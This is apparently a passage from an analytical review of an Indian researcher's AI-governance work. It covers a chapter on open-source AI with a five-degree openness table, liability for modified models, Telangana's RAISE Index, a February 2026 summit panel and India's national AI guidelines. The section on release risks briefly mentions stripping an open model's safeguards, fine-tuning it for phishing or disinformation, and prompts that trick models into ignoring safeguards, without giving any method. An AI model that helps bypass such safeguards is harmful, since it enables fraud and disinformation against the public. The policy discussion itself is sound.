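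The healthcare list is more demanding. It calls for interpretable systems, whose reasoning a person can follow, which is close to what the 2023 paper recommended for decisions about people's liberty. It also includes informed consent, which gives a patient the chance to refuse, while a borrower mostly gets education. Choice of model could help a borrower if it required the bank to use a model simple enough to explain a refusal, but Sahiba doesn't propose that. "Compliance with regulation" adds little, because a bank already has to obey its regulator.

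Sahiba also points out that one tool can serve several principles. This makes the list of nine less daunting for a small lender or clinic, which could use one audit to check a system's fairness and reliability.

### Five degrees of openness

*Towards a Responsible AI Framework for Open-Source AI Systems*, by Shekar and Meemansa Agarwal, is a chapter in the book edited by Chandola and Sarma. It began as a paper for the Kolkata workshop a year earlier, and parts of it are out of date. For example, it describes India's AI Safety Institute as "proposed", but the government was discussing how to fund the institute by the time the book came out.

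Shekar and Agarwal consider open-source AI a "necessity" for India. Start-ups and researchers can build on a shared model without paying for the computing power to train one, and can adapt it to local needs in farming, healthcare and finance. Outsiders can audit the model for bias. They also expect open models to make India less dependent on foreign technology. The models they name would do so only partly, because they come from French and American companies. India would be free of any one supplier's prices and terms of access, but would still need foreign companies to keep releasing new models.

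The chapter's figures show that open models are common. In a survey of more than 700 senior developers and leaders in 41 countries, 72% of respondents from technology organisations and 63% of those from other sectors reported using an open model. About 66% of the foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) released in 2023 were open access. The evidence of economic benefit is weaker because it comes from a European Commission study of open-source software in general, which found that about €1 billion of investment in 2018 produced €65 billion to €95 billion of economic impact.

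No definition of open-source AI is universally accepted, and Shekar and Agarwal argue that a split between "open" and "closed" hides too many differences. They adapt a five-step scale from New America, a US think tank. A model's place on the scale depends largely on whether its developer releases the source code, the training data and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

| Degree | What the developer releases | Examples in the chapter |
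|---|---|---|
| Full openness | Code and weights, with clear documentation of the training data and methods | Mistral |
| High openness | Code and weights, but little or nothing about the training data | Llama |
| Partial openness | Code, but no weights | Grok |
| Limited access | No code or weights; people use the model through an app or a connection to the company's servers | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude |
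| Fully closed | Nothing, and outsiders have no access | Companies' internal systems |

At least two of the table's examples are in the wrong row. Mistral has released the weights of many of its models but has not clearly documented their training data, so by the table's definitions it belongs beside Llama. xAI, which makes Grok, released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, almost a year before the workshop. It kept newer versions closed at the time, so the table would need to name versions as well as companies.

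The mistake about Grok is the more serious one. Anyone who has a model's weights can run and change it without the developer's knowledge, but the code alone isn't enough to run the trained model. The table's most important distinction is therefore between "high" and "partial" openness, and the chapter puts Grok in the wrong one of those two categories.

### What developers lose when they release a model

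Shekar and Agarwal describe three risks. The first is loss of control. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, block an abusive user and fix a weakness when someone finds one. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of these things. Releasing a safer version later doesn't help much, because copies of the old one remain on other websites.

The second risk is misuse. People can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, or train it further to produce phishing emails or disinformation. The chapter also includes prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. These work on closed models too, but the developer of an open model can't respond to them.

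The third is weak enforcement. Developers can attach ethical conditions to a licence but, Shekar and Agarwal say, have no practical way to make users comply. This is convincing when the user is an anonymous fraudster, but less so when it is a bank or a hospital, which the developer can identify and take to court.

### Liability for modified models

Despite these risks, Shekar and Agarwal warn against laws that hold developers accountable for everything produced by their models or by other people's versions of them. Users can change an open model to generate illegal content, so such laws could punish contributors for something they neither did nor could prevent. They add that most work on responsible AI has studied private companies, and that its remedies may not suit open-source projects, which have different structures and incentives.

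The argument is strong when someone has altered the model, but much weaker when the original model causes the harm, because the developer chose what to train it on and when to release it. A developer who knows it can't recall a model arguably has more reason to be careful before releasing it. The chapter treats the two cases together and doesn't cover who should compensate a victim in either.

The 2023 framework contains a partial answer that the chapter doesn't use. A lender that downloads a model and retrains it to assess borrowers could take on both sets of duties, like a company that builds its own system. The original developer would then be responsible only for its own work.

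### Proposals for governing open models

Shekar and Agarwal would begin with metrics for openness, so that rules can vary with how much a developer has released. They say developers should test their models before release and let red-teamers retrain them to see what a hostile user could do. They also want developers to leave dangerous material out of the training data instead of relying only on filters added afterwards. This is one of the chapter's best ideas, since removing a filter is easier than teaching a model something it never learned.

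They also want standards bodies and industry groups to agree on norms for sharing models, with tighter limits on access to the more sensitive components. This would help with loss of control, but only by making some models less open. In another chapter of the same book, the researcher Sukriti writes that democratic control of AI may require limits on access when misuse would be serious, and that those limits make it harder to open AI development to more people.

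The remaining proposals concern what happens after release. An incident repository would collect reports of safety problems so that developers and regulators could spot patterns, which could inform later releases. Within open-source projects, maintainers, contributors and rotating reviewers would share oversight, and community members could flag risks.

Shared oversight suits a project run by volunteers, but the open models in the chapter's table come from companies. Meta alone decides whether to release the next Llama, and the chapter doesn't explain why it would let a rotating panel of outsiders delay that release.

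### The RAISE Index

The southern Indian state of Telangana launched Aikam, an autonomous AI body, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Digital Watch's *Telangana launches Aikam to scale AI deployment* describes it as an attempt to move from pilot projects to large-scale use through training, support for start-ups, public datasets and computing power. The first edition of the Responsible AI Standard and Ethics (RAISE) Index came out at the same event. Analytics India Magazine's *Telangana Launches Aikam, Global AI Innovation Entity, at Davos* calls the index a "quantifiable framework" for turning principles into measurable standards across the AI lifecycle.

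A speech a month later, at the panel that Shekar moderated, gives a fuller description. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Building the Next Wave of AI* (2026) labels the speaker only as "Moderator", but he was probably Phani Nagarjuna, Aikam's founding chief executive, because he spoke on behalf of Aikam and Rizvi later mentioned what "Fani" had said at the beginning.

According to the speech, Aikam and The Dialogue worked on the index for about a year and a half. It scores the safety and responsibility of an AI system during development and in use, and companies can test their own systems against it. The assessment is "phase-based", meaning the benchmarks depend on how mature the company is. The speaker said Aikam would keep revising the index through pilots and consultation.

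The index also combines requirements from the EU AI Act, NIST's risk framework, Singapore's guidelines and the UK's work on AI assurance, so a company that sells in several countries could do one assessment instead of four. But a good score wouldn't prove that the company had complied with the law. The EU Act is binding and sets different duties for different kinds of system, while NIST's framework is voluntary.

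Adjusting the benchmarks to a company's maturity makes the index easier for start-ups to use. But the danger of a tool that diagnoses patients depends on what the tool does, however new the company that makes it. Neither the speech nor the launch reports state whether a high-risk product has to meet the full standard from the start.

The 2023 paper had proposed accredited, independent auditors, whereas the RAISE Index relies on self-assessment, at least in its first edition. Aikam also promotes the start-ups it hopes will use the index. A company could learn a lot from an honest self-assessment, but its customers have less reason to trust a score it gave itself.

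Two institutions produced the index, and Shekar's role in it is unclear. The launch reports name no individual authors. At the panel, Rizvi thanked Shekar for moderating and credited the tool to The Dialogue and Aikam.

### The February 2026 panel

The panel took place at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026. Shekar's guests were Arundhati Bhattacharya of the software company Salesforce; Karna Chokshi, whose company builds AI voice agents; and Ankush Sabharwal, whose company supplies AI systems to large organisations, including the armed forces.

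Shekar asked Bhattacharya how a global company balances rapid innovation with trust and customer protection. Bhattacharya said Salesforce had an office that reviewed every product for humane and ethical use before release. She also called for a global compact against the misuse of AI. Shekar replied that responsibility depends on an organisation's ethos as well as its technology, and that a compact was something "we should all strive towards".

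He then asked Chokshi about the difficulties smaller companies face. Chokshi said they would struggle if governance looked like a 200-page PDF, so his company builds checks into the product. These checks run when the agent receives a request, before it acts on another system and before it answers. The agent hands over to a person when it should not answer alone. Chokshi later proposed turning compliance rules into open-source software components that any company could plug into its agents. The transcript shows that this idea was Chokshi's, although Digital Watch's summary of the session attributes it to Sabharwal.

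This kind of software could check whether an agent had read out a required warning about an investment. A rule against unfair treatment would be harder to check, because a company can often test compliance only by comparing many decisions.

Responding to Chokshi's first answer, Shekar said The Dialogue also keeps talking about the "productization of responsible AI", in which responsibility becomes part of a product's value and a reason to buy it. The 2023 paper relied on a similar incentive when it proposed accreditation as a competitive advantage. Shekar's other comments as moderator mostly summarised what his guests had said, so they are weak evidence of his own views.

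The guests disagreed on where to keep data. Sabharwal's clients want full control, and some want the computer in the same room. Bhattacharya argued that companies need shared cloud systems because the hardware is expensive, and that software can protect the data there. The question matters to a privacy researcher, but Shekar didn't ask the two to respond to each other. Bhattacharya had to leave early and the session was short of time.

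Shekar also has speaker profiles on the websites of 4YFN and Berlin Science Week, but neither lists a session. The Berlin page has a banner for the November 2024 festival, but the page was already online that May, so the banner doesn't show that he spoke there.

### The government's AI guidelines

MeitY appointed a committee in July 2025 to draft national guidelines for AI, and the government released them that November. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an explainer published just before the summit, lists their seven principles, or "sutras":

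1. Trust is the foundation
2. People first
3. Innovation over restraint
4. Fairness and equity
5. Accountability
6. Understandable by design
7. Safety, resilience and sustainability

The third principle prioritizes responsible innovation over caution when other things are equal. Deccan Chronicle's *Hyderabad To Play Key Role As Test-Bed For India’s ‘Light-Touch’ AI Rules* says the guidelines expect companies to obey existing laws and adopt voluntary codes on matters such as privacy and fairness.

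Several recommendations resemble proposals that Shekar had co-written. The committee wanted to build on existing laws, fill gaps with amendments and consider new laws in the long term, much as the 2023 paper had suggested. It also proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across government, a task the paper had not assigned to anyone. Each party's duties and liability would depend on its function, the risk and the care it had taken. But the government still had not settled how to divide liability, and the Press Information Bureau acknowledges that the position of developers, deployers and end-users is unclear.

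These similarities are not evidence that Shekar or The Dialogue influenced the guidelines. The Federal's *India's AI governance guidelines* traces the principles to an earlier Reserve Bank of India committee. Relying on existing law already had broad support in 2024, when Mohanty and Sahu published their interviews.

The national incident database that the guidelines recommend also closely resembles the repository in the open-source chapter. In this case the idea seems to have passed from the government to the chapter, because Shekar and Agarwal credit it to the government's AI advisory group and cite a MeitY report from January 2025. The drafting committee had to consider public feedback, but it is unclear whether The Dialogue sent any.
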